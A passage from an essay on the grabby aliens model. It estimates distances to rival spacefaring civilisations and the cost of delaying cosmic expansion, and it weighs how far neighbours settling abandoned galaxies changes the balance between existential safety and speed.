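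The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Most stars will last much longer than the Sun, and life probably had to pass several very unlikely steps before it produced a civilisation. If there are n of these steps, the chance of passing all of them within a given time rises with the nth power of that time. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, on long-lived planets. Without some other limit, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would supply a limit, because civilisations that find the universe empty, as ours does, have to appear before grabby aliens fill it.

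The model has only three parameters:

- **The number of steps.** Hanson and colleagues estimate this from the history of life on Earth, including how soon life appeared and how long the planet will stay habitable. They use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They assume that humanity has appeared at a typical time for a civilisation that might become grabby.
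- **How fast they spread.** We see no alien territory in the sky. If aliens spread slowly, we probably would. If they spread at close to light speed, those near enough to see would mostly have arrived already, and we would not be here to look. This suggests that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

With these inputs, grabby aliens already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, the centres of territories that size would be about 460 million to 3 billion light years apart. The table shows the values of 3/D for travel at light speed.

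| Distance to rivals (light years) | Share lost to a year's delay | Delay that loses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 1 in 150 million | 1.5 million years |
| 2 billion | 1 in 670 million | 6.7 million years |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| 16.5 billion | 1 in 5.5 billion | 55 million years |

The meeting times give almost the same range, from 1 in 130 million to 1 in 1.3 billion. So even if space is crowded, there is plenty of time for any delay people are likely to consider. With rivals at the nearest of these distances, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 90.1% would still make up for a delay of about 170,000 years.

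Delays of hundreds of millions of years matter more than short ones. A civilisation alone in the reachable universe would lose about 30% of the galaxies it could have reached by waiting two billion years. If there were rivals two billion light years away, spreading at light speed, a civilisation that waited that long would lose everything, because they would reach its home before it left.

A civilisation that delays expansion could not safely wait for a warning. Ord calculates that aliens spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when we first saw them. The faster they spread, the less time we would have between seeing them and meeting them. They could also hide by postponing visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer overtake their frontier. If they were patient, they might lose little by doing so.

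*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether we would notice alien expansion. If machines spread without harvesting the energy of whole galaxies, an apparently empty sky is only weak evidence that nobody is spreading. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case we can't infer from the sky how fast aliens travel. They also say their model is plausibly over-simplified. Its case for nearby rivals depends on there being a real puzzle about why humans appeared so early, and that puzzle mostly disappears if only planets of fairly short-lived stars can produce advanced life. The distances in the table are therefore reasonable values to test, but no firm evidence supports them.

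### Whether galaxies settled by others are lost

When a border moves half a light year, the galaxies on the other side of it do not stay empty. Someone else settles them. If those settlers produce a fraction u of the value that the late civilisation would have produced there, the share of value lost is

(1 − u) × 3/D

If rivals two billion light years away do half as well as we would, the loss is 1 in 1.3 billion. If they do at least 88% as well, the loss is smaller than it would be in an empty universe, where nobody would use the missing galaxies. If they do equally well, moving the border loses nothing. If they fill their galaxies with suffering, u is negative and the loss is larger than 3/D.

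*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* separates two claims. The first is that other civilisations will take most of the available resources whether or not humanity ever spreads into space. The second is that they will produce about as much value from those resources as humanity would. A companion essay, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimates that if humanity never expanded, others would take at least 84% of what it would have had. That estimate depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of choice in which people count their own decision as evidence about what similar civilisations elsewhere will decide. The second claim rests largely on the idea that humanity is probably typical, which is hard to test with a single example.

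These claims also weaken the case for caution. A blogger wrote in 2007 that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if the universe were very probably occupied already, but had found no plausible argument for this. The grabby aliens model has since provided one. If humanity died out and other civilizations took 84% of the galaxies it would have had, and used them equally well, extinction would lose 16% of the value at stake instead of all of it.

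Neighbours who would settle the galaxies we left make safety less important in absolute terms, but they don't make speed more important. If they are as good as we are, losing a strip of galaxies to them at the border loses no value, while our extinction still loses the 16% that nobody else would reach. If they are half as good, extinction loses 58% of the value and each galaxy they take at the border loses 50% of its value, so the balance between safety and speed barely changes.
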